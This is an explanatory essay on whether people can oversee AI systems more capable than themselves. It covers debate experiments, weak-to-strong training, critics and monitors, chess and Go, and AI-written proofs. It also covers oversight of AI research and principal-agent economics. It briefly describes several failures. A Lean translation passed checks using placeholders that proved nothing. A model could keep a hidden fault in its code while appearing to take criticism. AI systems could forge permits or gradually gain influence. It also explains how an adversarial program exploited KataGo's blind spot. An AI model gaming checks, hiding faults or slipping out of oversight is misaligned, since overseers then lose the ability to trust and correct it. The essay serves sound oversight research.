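If an AI is better than people at mathematics, giving them the same textbook won't make them as good as the AI. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tested debate with and without information hidden from the judge, using nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, the judge had the same material as the debaters. Five of these covered subjects including mathematics, logic and science, and the sixth combined text with images.

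Kenton and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argue both sides of each debate. The judges were two weaker models of similar ability, a much weaker one, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The researchers compared debate with both consultancy and the judge working alone. The second comparison is the harder test, because a judge that does as well alone has gained nothing from the debate.

When judges couldn't see the article, debate helped all but the weakest of them. Letting judges read the article helped more, even for weak judges. An overseer who can get the original documents should therefore read them if she has time, rather than only listen to two experts argue about them.

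With nothing hidden, debate still beat consultancy, but it hardly beat the judge working alone:

| Judge, on questions with nothing hidden | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, much weaker than the debaters | Worse |
| GPT-3.5, weaker | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, weaker | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, equal to the debaters | Worse |

The weakest judge was probably too weak to use the arguments, and the strongest had no gap in skill to overcome. The two judges in between are therefore the best test of such a gap, and they gained little or nothing.

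Debate helped much less here, perhaps because nothing was hidden from the judge. A good quotation from a hidden article gives her information she could not have had, but when she can already see everything, she has to recognize that one chain of reasoning is better than another, and this may require some of the skill she lacks. The father who can check his daughter's answer to a quadratic equation may not be helped by hearing her argue with a friend about which of two methods is valid.

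A less discouraging explanation is that the judges may have been bad at an unfamiliar task, since developers train language models mostly to answer questions, not to judge arguments. Kenton and colleagues expect that some practice in judging would help. The only evidence they report on the judges' reasoning is that the judges often did worse when they reasoned step by step before deciding, perhaps because they relied on their own weaker reasoning and ignored the debaters' better arguments. More rounds of debate did not help either.

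In consultancy, the expert has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy an easy method to beat. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the expert argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On questions with nothing hidden from the judge, the expert chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would also be right 84% of the time but would never catch a mistake. The judges behaved rather like this, and the expert convinced them about as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

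When another model argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. On the questions with nothing hidden, the strongest judge was about as accurate overall with debate as without it, and the weaker judges were less accurate with it. Whether debate is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the payroll manager rejects a good program, she can use last month's on Friday, but if she approves a bad one, some of her 6,000 colleagues won't be paid correctly. She should probably accept quite a few false alarms to catch one more real fault.

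Stronger debaters also made judges slightly more accurate, though the effect was weaker than in the experiments with stories. Developers had not trained any of the models in these experiments through debate. The researchers only instructed them to argue, and earlier training had encouraged them to be honest. A system that had practiced winning debates millions of times might argue better on both sides, so the results do not show how well judges would evaluate its arguments.

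### Can a weak teacher train a strong student?

Besides judging each answer as it appears, an overseer can use her judgments to train the system, and hope that it learns what she meant even where she was mistaken. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it answer new questions, and trained a much larger model on those answers, including the mistakes. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

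They measured success by how much of the gap between teacher and perfectly taught student the weak teacher's student makes up:

share of the gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (perfectly taught student − weak teacher).

If the weak teacher scores 60%, her student 75% and the perfectly taught student 90%, the share is 15/30, or one half. If the student only copied the teacher, the share would be zero.

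Among these early studies, this one comes closest to testing a gap in general ability. The models differed in the computing power used to train them by a factor of up to ten million, and they differed on many kinds of task. In nearly every case, the student did better than its teacher. How much better depended on the task:

- On 22 tests of language and reasoning, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the typical share was about 25%.
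- On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the gap was small and almost nothing when the teacher was very weak. With the same teacher, a stronger student recovered a *smaller* share.
- When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

A student can learn from answers that are sometimes wrong, because they can still show the student which of its existing abilities to use. For example, a beginner in Italian could teach a native speaker to sort sentences into correct and incorrect ones without telling her what the two groups mean. Even if he puts some sentences in the wrong group, she will soon guess what he is trying to do and sort new sentences better than he can, because she already knows the language.

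Burns and colleagues similarly explain their results by saying that the strong models had already learned a great deal from text, and that the weak labels brought out some of that knowledge. This suggests that a weak overseer may be able to direct a system toward a task she can't do herself. It also explains why results can be poor when the system hasn't already learned the concept she has in mind. The results were least encouraging for predicting people's preferences, which is probably the most relevant of the three tasks because developers use such predictions to train chatbots to behave well.

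The student may also learn the teacher's mistakes. If the beginner always rejects sentences that start with a verb, the Italian may conclude that this is part of the rule. On the preference task, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse as they learned to copy the errors. Stopping training at the best point would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with mathematical bounds. In its analysis, the weak teacher has to be fairly accurate, its confidence has to match its accuracy, and the student must not train on its labels for too long.

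On the language tests, Burns and colleagues got much better results by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, including those that contradicted the teacher. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the typical share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Relying on this method for oversight would be risky, because it works if the student's own answers are better than the teacher's. The researchers could confirm this because they had the correct answers. If a system disagreed with its overseer because it was pursuing a different goal, the method could strengthen the disagreement.

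A weak model can also teach a strong one through a chain, in which each model teaches a slightly stronger one. On the chess puzzles, the final student did better than if the weakest model had taught it directly. The chain helped only a little on the language tests and not at all on the preference task. It resembles nested oversight, except that no model has to pass an inspection before it teaches the next.

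These results may be too optimistic about humans supervising a superintelligence, for two reasons. First, the strong models were trained on a lot of text by people who were good at tasks like these, so they already had examples of competent answers. No such text exists at a superhuman level. Second, a future model may be very good at predicting how people think, including where they go wrong, so it might learn to say what a person would say more easily than it learns to say what is true. In the experiments, larger student models copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller ones did. But those mistakes came from small language models, and a large model may imitate human mistakes more easily.

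Training a student that outperforms its teacher does not give the teacher effective oversight. Suppose the payroll manager's imperfect judgments train a system that recognizes faulty code better than she does. When it approves a program that looks faulty to her, she doesn't know whether she missed something or the system learned the wrong rule, so she needs other evidence before she can trust it.

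### Critics and monitors

Commenting on an answer may be easier for a weak model than deciding whether the answer is right. A reader who can't write a novel can still say that the ending feels rushed. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weaker one comment on the answer, and the strong one revise it.

| Test | Strong model alone | With a weak critic |
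|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following precise instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The critic had between a fifth and a quarter as many parameters as the strong model. It was clearly weaker on the mathematics test, where it could solve only 40% of the problems alone. Both models saw the same questions, so the gap between them was in ability, not information.

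The improvements in science and mathematics are small. On the 60 mathematics problems, the strong model went from 43 correct answers to 45. The improvement in following instructions is much larger, but some of it may come from revising an answer, whether or not the comment is useful. In one comparison, Jin and colleagues gave the strong model four attempts at each task and counted a success if any of them was right. It succeeded in 72.3% of cases alone and 84.6% with the critic's comments. It still succeeded in 81.6% of cases when the comments were chosen, where possible, because they had once turned a right answer into a wrong one. The baseline did not include a strong model that reviewed its own work a second time, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the content of the comments and how much from revising.

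On the science questions, the content of the comments clearly mattered. With four attempts, the strong model succeeded 74.8% of the time alone, 77.3% with ordinary comments and 68.2% with the bad ones, so bad comments can make a strong model do worse than it does alone.

Jin and colleagues also used the comments to train the strong model, keeping only those that were useful and led to a correct final answer. An overseer who can't tell whether the final program works wouldn't know which of her comments to keep. She would have the same problem if several attempts were counted as one success, because she would still have to pick out the right attempt. The strong model in this experiment was also trying to improve. A model trying to preserve a hidden fault in its code could acknowledge the critic's comments and fix something else.

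Monitoring does not depend on the system's cooperation in the same way. In *The Oversight Gap*, nine monitors scored an average of 39.1 percentage points below the attainable score. Any link between this shortfall and the monitors' capability was too weak to show in so small a sample. The newest monitors are well behind today's best models, but the study also tested what they were missing.

The monitors' main difficulty was noticing how a system's behavior differed between two runs. When they imagined the second run, they did no better than guessing (50.4%). When they had a real second run and a rule for comparing the two, they scored 90%. With a stored record of the correct value but no such rule, they scored only 68.2%. With both the record and a rule, the six models tested scored 100%.

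In this case, better evidence and a better procedure helped the monitors more than greater intelligence could have. They could not have worked out what happened in a run they had not seen, however hard they thought. The payroll manager is in a similar position if she reads the code for hours but never runs it on last month's data, for which she already knows every correct salary.

The same study contains a warning about using AI to check AI. Two leading models had judged an earlier version of the test sound, but a simple statistical check later found a bias that invalidated three of the findings.

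### From moderate gaps to very large ones

In each of these experiments, someone could have checked the model's answers. The debate judges could have read the stories, and the other tasks came with correct answers. Any test of this kind needs an expert or an answer key, so it can't include work that no human has any way to check. Larger or more careful studies would have the same limitation.

The judges also had abilities that a much larger gap might take away. In the story debates, they understood every quotation and could tell what it implied. If the hidden text were instead a proof in a branch of mathematics that the judge had never studied, the software could still confirm that a line was in the proof, but the judge could not tell which side it supported. A judge who reached 88% on the stories may have to guess unless the debaters can explain the line in steps she understands.

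Some of the results get worse as the gap widens or moves from information to ability. Debate helped a lot when the judge couldn't see the story, but very little when the judge and debaters could see the same question. The chess students recovered less of the performance gap as they became stronger, but on the language tests stronger students recovered more of it. Because these trends conflict, extending any one of them to a superintelligence would be arbitrary. Stronger debaters could also improve results, since many errors in the story debates came from poor arguments on the honest side.

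The dishonest debaters were students playing a game or models following an instruction, so it is also uncertain how the systems would behave if deception served their own goals. Michael and colleagues point out that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. If so, a more capable system would be more likely to find them, and the high scores of today's judges would not carry over.

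Researchers could test much larger gaps than they have so far. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders label the examples for a strong model. Children of that age could also judge debates between lawyers about a contract, with adult experts checking their verdicts. The children would be far behind the lawyers in information, skill and general ability. If debate helped them about as much as it helps untrained adults, a gap in general ability would matter less than many people expect. If the children did no better than chance, researchers could repeat the test with children of ten, twelve and fourteen to see whether the benefit of debate appears gradually or suddenly.

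## How well do people oversee AI in fields where it already outperforms them?

The experiments with weaker judges used moderate gaps and questions with known answers. In chess and Go, programs have been far better than people for years, and AI has recently started to produce mathematics and software faster than experts can read it. These gaps are real, though no one designed these cases to test oversight.

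### Chess and its rating gap

The best human chess player, Magnus Carlsen, has a rating of about 2,840. Stockfish, a free program, has a rating of about 3,650 on a well-known list of chess programs. By the Elo formula, a gap of roughly 800 points means Carlsen should score on average about one point in 100 games, for example by drawing two and losing 98.

This is only a rough estimate because the two ratings come from separate lists. Carlsen earned his against people, and Stockfish earned its against other programs. Adding 200 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs, but it would make Carlsen appear 1,000 points behind. Connecting the lists would take many serious games between people and programs, and hardly anyone plays those now because the result is not in doubt.

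For a while, a person and a chess program working together played better than either did alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also used programs. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer. Programs at the time still misjudged some long-term plans, so a person who knew when to distrust them could improve on their play.

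That advantage has largely disappeared. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use programs, and nearly all games at the highest level end in draws. Play may be so close to perfect that neither people nor better programs can improve the results, so the draws don't prove that the human partners contribute nothing. But a person who overrules Stockfish because a move looks wrong to her will usually make the position worse.

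### Learning from a stronger player

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would not normally have played. Some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would choose it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to admire the move once they saw how the stone worked with others across the board.

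An overseer with the power to veto bad moves might well have vetoed this one. She would have needed the rest of the game, and probably some study afterwards, to see that it was good. (In the fourth game, Lee found a move that the program had considered about equally unlikely, and won. It was AlphaGo's only loss of the match.)

People can also learn from a superhuman program more systematically. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new chess concepts inside AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns it used to choose moves, then selected positions that illustrated each one. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions.

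Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge about chess that people lack but can learn. This is some evidence against the claim that people cannot understand a superhuman system's concepts. The evidence is limited because the study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also selected concepts that looked teachable, so the study could not show whether AlphaZero has other concepts that nobody can learn.

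### Blind spots in Go programs

Superhuman programs can also have weaknesses that much weaker players can exploit. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Ordinary amateurs could beat this new program, yet it eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its main trick was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones, which it then surrounded. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method from these games and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

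Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses against the attack in 2024: training on positions taken from it, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat every defended program, mostly with variations of the same trick.

The attackers had practiced against a copy of KataGo that stayed the same while they searched for its faults. An overseer would have less opportunity to find faults in a system that kept changing, or that she could try only once, so the results don't mean that a weak overseer can usually outwit a strong system. They are bad news for anyone who wants to use a superhuman AI as a judge, because a system that performs very well on average may still have a fault that an opponent can find.

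### Mathematics: is the proof valid?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Some came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

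Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had such a proof. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports 162 checked manuscripts, or 22% of the total. Both figures may be right, since 42% of 372 families is 156, and many manuscripts are companions to a main result.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722 because of a sign error, such as a plus that should have been a minus. The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on its construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped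 researchers*. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it.

Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The true error rate may be higher, because nobody could have examined all the others in a few days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean check. Nobody has published a comparison of error rates in the checked and unchecked manuscripts, but Lean would normally reject a proof in which a wrong sign made the next step invalid.

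The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, or about 1,100 hours for 372 results, which many computers could share. A specialist who spent one working week on each manuscript would need about 14 years for all 722. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding it, but here people would still have fallen behind without Lean.

### Does it prove the right thing?

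A Lean check guarantees only that the formal proof establishes the formal statement. Suppose a paper claims to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is an unsolved problem, but its Lean file proves only that every even number is divisible by 2. The file would pass, and someone who knows the problem would have to read the formal statement to catch the mismatch.

Park (2026) describes two less obvious cases in *Automation Without Understanding*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One team then had an automated system translate the proof into Lean. Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation, but only by assuming the two deepest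 results that the proof needs. Someone who saw only that the files passed would not have known about the placeholders or the assumptions.

A month before the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

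A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. The paper's version of Lemma 8.6 is stronger than the version proved in Lean, according to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). The Lean check therefore does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The Clay institute has called the problem "apparently" solved but has not finished its own long review, as Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports.

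A dispute about another of the seven problems is over whether the statement proved matches the problem. On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. It gave the 1,147-page manuscript to five physicists, who at first kept it private and later released the Lean code. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official problem description excludes this form unless the proof also establishes certain properties of the theory, and the post argues that OpenAI's proof does not.

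The physicists later released the manuscript and further assessments. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a second post on the same blog, the assessments mainly check that the Lean code matches the written claims, and those of two related results are very incomplete. The blog is openly hostile to OpenAI's announcement, so its judgment shouldn't settle the matter. But having a computer check each step can't settle it either, because the disagreement is about whether the theorem deserves its description.

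### Does anyone understand it?

A valid proof of the intended statement may still teach people very little. Park distinguishes the proof, which is a product, from understanding, which is a capacity people have to develop. When OpenAI announced the result on Erdős's conjecture, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument, simplified it and put it into terms others could use. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the result to a leading journal without hesitation if a human had submitted it.

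Nine experts can do this for one proof, but not easily for hundreds. Infobae cites a mathematician who called some of the 722 texts "AI slop", and another who said a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favorite problems. A third found that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier ones did. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better explanations and citations in future releases. According to Mediafax, an advisory group that OpenAI consulted called publication only a first step toward human understanding.

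How much the lack of understanding matters depends on what people want to do with the result. An engineer who only needs to know that a formula is correct could rely on the Lean proof, if someone has confirmed that it proves the right formula. A mathematician who wants to extend the method has to understand it. An overseer may be in either position. A valid proof she can't follow is of little help if she has to decide whether a new method is safe to use in a situation the theorem doesn't cover.

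### When AI does AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation of AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a way to think about how this affects oversight. They define the *oversight gap* as

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved.

Suppose a research team produces work that needs 100 hours of review a week and reviews 70 hours' worth, leaving a gap of 30 hours. With AI, the team produces three times as much work, which needs 300 hours of review. AI tools also help the reviewers double their output to 140 hours' worth. The gap grows to 160 hours, even though the team reviews more work than before.

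Automation could also narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems can take over routine work and leave researchers more time for review. The systems produce detailed logs, people can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept, and they may come to make fewer errors than people. But researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes, and faster progress makes each decision more consequential. An organization may also fail to use the staff and tools it has for good oversight, because of cost or negligence.

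*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) provides some evidence from public software projects on which effect is larger. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were in common use, with three quarters up to June 2026, in more than 2,000 collections of code from 224 organizations.

| Measure | Early 2024 | By mid-2026 |
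|---|---|---|
| Code per regular contributor (median change) | – | +183% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, AI-assisted changes | 100% | 36% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, other changes | 100% | 46% |
| Share of other changes that a person reviewed | about 80% | about 80% |

The changes in which the researchers found no trace of AI may still include some AI-written code. People reviewed AI-assisted changes somewhat less often than the others, but the difference disappears when each contributor counts equally. For accounts that use automation tools to submit very large numbers of changes, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

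The first three rows suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before but spread them over almost three times as much code. This comparison is rough because the figures for code and comments cover different groups of contributions. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, because reviewers may have had less to criticize or may have left minor corrections to AI tools. And public projects may differ from work inside AI companies, where the most important code is secret.

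Some people inside those companies describe a similar change. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite a randomized experiment in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well, were worse at finding errors, and were not significantly faster on average. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts could not understand. If so, the first problems would come from a gap that is plainly one of degree.

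### Asking people to explain the work

They propose a *comprehension audit*, which resembles the oral defense of a thesis. An independent auditor selects a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and gives the people responsible for it short notice. In a meeting, these people have to explain how it works, why they designed it that way and how it might fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer the questions. For each important aspect, at least one of them has to know the answer. They do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can yet do that reliably.

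If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they understand it. Auditors need only a sample to detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one that would. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

No company has tried these audits, and a team might pass by studying intensively for the meeting. A pass would also show only that people understand the work, which could still be unsafe. But the audits would test the epistemic access that effective oversight requires, which few existing checks do.

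Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose something similar for the person who decides whether to deploy an AI system. She would have to show that she can explain the case for the system's safety, reason about it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. She would also have to list what she does not understand and say whether it matters. The researchers worked out such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on a real decision-maker.

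### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI systems write out a chain of reasoning before they act, and a person or another AI can check it for signs of error or misconduct. Chan and colleagues count these records among the things that could make AI research easier to oversee than human research. A manager can read every note an AI wrote before reaching a conclusion, but could hardly ask the same of an employee.

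The notes help only if they reflect what leads to the system's decisions and the reader can follow them. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, had become harder to monitor. Overseers therefore cannot assume that a method that worked on one generation of models will work as well on the next.

The volume of AI output is also a problem. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who said that people there now have to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first has produced. That may be a sensible use of time, but if both copies have the same blind spot, the second may miss what the first got wrong, as one copy of KataGo would probably miss the danger to another copy's ring of stones.

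### Why some fields are easier to oversee

Differences in ability alone do not explain how well people can judge AI in these fields. A beginner can see that Stockfish has checkmated Carlsen, while an expert may not be able to tell whether a modest change to a training program is sound. Three other features seem to matter:

| Field | Clear test of success | Time to check | Mistakes that people can undo |
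|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes, the result of the game | Ample after the game | Yes, they can play again |
| Mathematics | Yes for formal proofs, less so for what they mean | Ample for one proof, too little for hundreds | Mostly, by correcting or withdrawing a paper |
| AI research and software | Only for some properties | Often short | Sometimes, but flaws can carry over into trained models |

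In mathematics, the second and third features partly made up for each other. There was too little time to check everything before publication, but withdrawing three papers after a day did little harm. The same delay could do much more harm in AI research. If a flaw in a training method has already affected a model, the company may have to retrain it, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that the company may not even detect the flaw.

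The payroll manager is in between. She can't use last month's salaries to test a rule that first applies next year, and even if she goes back to the old program, she may find it hard to recover money that has already gone to the wrong accounts. She could improve her position without becoming a better programmer, for example by delaying the switch or running both programs side by side for a month.

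The comparison covers too few fields to show how much each feature contributes. It may also make oversight look easier than it will be in other fields. Training an AI by rewarding success is easiest where success is clear, which is one reason AI overtook people so early in chess and Go. So the fields with the longest record of superhuman AI are also the ones where people can most easily tell whether it has succeeded.

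## Can people keep authority over systems they do not fully understand?

People routinely direct experts who know far more than they do. Patients decide whether surgeons may operate, although they could not do the operation or follow a lecture about it. If this works because of rules and institutions, and not because patients are nearly as capable as surgeons, similar arrangements might let people keep authority over a very capable AI.

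### What keeps experts in check

The patient can count on the surgeon wanting to keep his job and his reputation. She can ask a second surgeon, look up how his earlier patients fared, limit her consent to one procedure, and withdraw it at any time before the anesthetic. If he is negligent, she can sue. She does not need to understand surgery to do any of this, but she relies on other surgeons who do, because they give the second opinion, testify in court and decide whether he keeps his license. These checks can protect a patient who is far less capable than her surgeon because his colleagues are about as capable as he is, but a superintelligence would have no human peers to fill that role.

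People could still use incentives to influence an AI they do not fully understand, if it wanted what they offered. An AI that sincerely wants its overseers to succeed does not need overseers as intelligent as itself. If it works only in exchange for something, such as computing power, people need to keep enough power over the AI to withhold that reward.

Rival experts can protect someone much weaker than either of them, under the same conditions as in a debate between two AI systems. Liability is less promising, because an AI has no savings or license to lose. A court can hold the company behind it liable if someone can show what went wrong and the company can pay for the damage.

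Track records let people judge an agent without following its reasoning. Most legislators could not set interest rates, but they can see whether inflation is near its target, question the head of the central bank and eventually replace her. Rost expects two problems if the agent is far more capable than its judges. It may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and it may learn to influence the figures people use to assess it.

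People can limit an agent's power without having to judge the agent. An accountant with no access to the bank account can't empty it, however clever he is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* tested such limits in simulations of agents searching for useful discoveries. In a purely digital setting, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the steps also needed slow authorization, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. The simulation treats authorization only as a delay, so it does not cover an agent that forges a permit or talks an official into granting one.

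The right to stop an agent is of little use without the power to enforce it. In an emergency, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost points out that he was still a Roman among other Romans, who could have punished him for staying on. People would need similar power over an AI, or an AI that accepts being stopped.

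### Agents who know more than their principals

Economists who study delegation call the person who delegates the *principal* and the one who acts for her the *agent*. The agent usually knows things the principal doesn't and wants different things, so she has to either pay extra to keep him honest or accept worse work.

Suppose a night guard would need $20 to make up for the effort of staying awake through a shift. If he sleeps, his employer has a 50% chance of catching him. She can then refuse to pay him, but she cannot fine him. If she offered $20, he would rather sleep and take his 50% chance of being paid anyway. She has to offer at least $40 to make staying awake worthwhile. The extra $20 is an *agency rent*. If she had only a 10% chance of catching him, she would have to offer $200, and the rent would be $180.

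The guard's intelligence does not appear in this calculation. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse* that economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. They have found many other things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy information about results, and agents who can easily coordinate. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents they predict are still modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king choosing ministers, and suspects that the boy would be better off if the candidates were more capable.

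Hanson was answering Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or few complaints, while people gradually lose influence. Hanson thought this implied enormous agency rents, which nothing in the literature supports.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk*, examined that literature and asked several economists about it, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. In most models, the two are equally rational or the principal is more capable, as when a large firm deals with a customer who makes mistakes. The lack of reported problems with smarter agents is therefore weak evidence that people can keep authority over them, because economists have hardly studied that case.

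Much of Hanson's argument also depends on the qualifier "all else equal." A cleverer guard costs his employer more if he is harder to catch, and an AI that greatly outperforms its overseers may well be. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise if greater intelligence makes monitoring harder. Competition could lower those rents, since copying an AI is much easier than training another guard.

A more serious difficulty is that the principal in these models nearly always knows everything the agent could do. The employer knows that the guard might sleep. She can work out what it would cost to prevent this and decide not to hire him if the cost is too high, so she never expects to end up worse off than without a guard. But if he can also copy her keys for burglars, and this has never occurred to her, the calculation does not protect her. Carlier and Davidson argue that the most dramatic AI scenarios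 involve a system doing something harmful that nobody foresaw. Models in which the principal foresees every possible action can't show that such surprises are unlikely, because they exclude them by assumption.

In the discussion below Carlier and Davidson's article, Hanson replied that principals in ordinary working relationships are unaware of many things. He argued that if models that ignored this had missed a large share of real problems, economists would have had every reason to build better models. He also complained that people can dismiss any theory by saying its assumptions might be wrong. Carlier and Davidson conceded that surprises on the scale of these scenarios would break with past experience, which counts against the scenarios. But they thought a sudden and massive intelligence gap would make such a break fairly natural.

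Most models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, a reply to Hanson, Stuart Armstrong points out that human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it, so the argument depends on institutions or rivals that can punish an AI. Carlier and Davidson think punishment is plausible while AI systems are about as smart as people, or if other powerful AI systems help enforce the rules. They add that people would soon stop using systems they could not hold to an agreement, though one reader doubted that people would notice so quickly.

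Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario does not need unusually high rents. Suppose the guard saves his extra $20 every night for many years, then buys the company. The model covers his pay but not what he does with it. AI systems that earned ordinary rents could likewise end up with more influence than people, even if no single act of delegation went badly.

Economics therefore doesn't settle whether people can direct much more capable agents, but it identifies what to watch: how well people can monitor the agents, whether the agents compete, and whether anyone can enforce the rules. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same tools to AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals and argues that economists already have concepts for such behavior.

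### Power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who have its help.

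They accept chess as an exception because speed matters so much in it, but they expect few real-world tasks to be similar. When people need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the whole system.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control in two steps. An AI gains power by becoming more capable, and then people can no longer control how it uses that power. Those who fear superintelligence mostly have little hope of preventing the first step, so they try to make sure that a powerful AI would have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step by keeping capable systems from acquiring much power.

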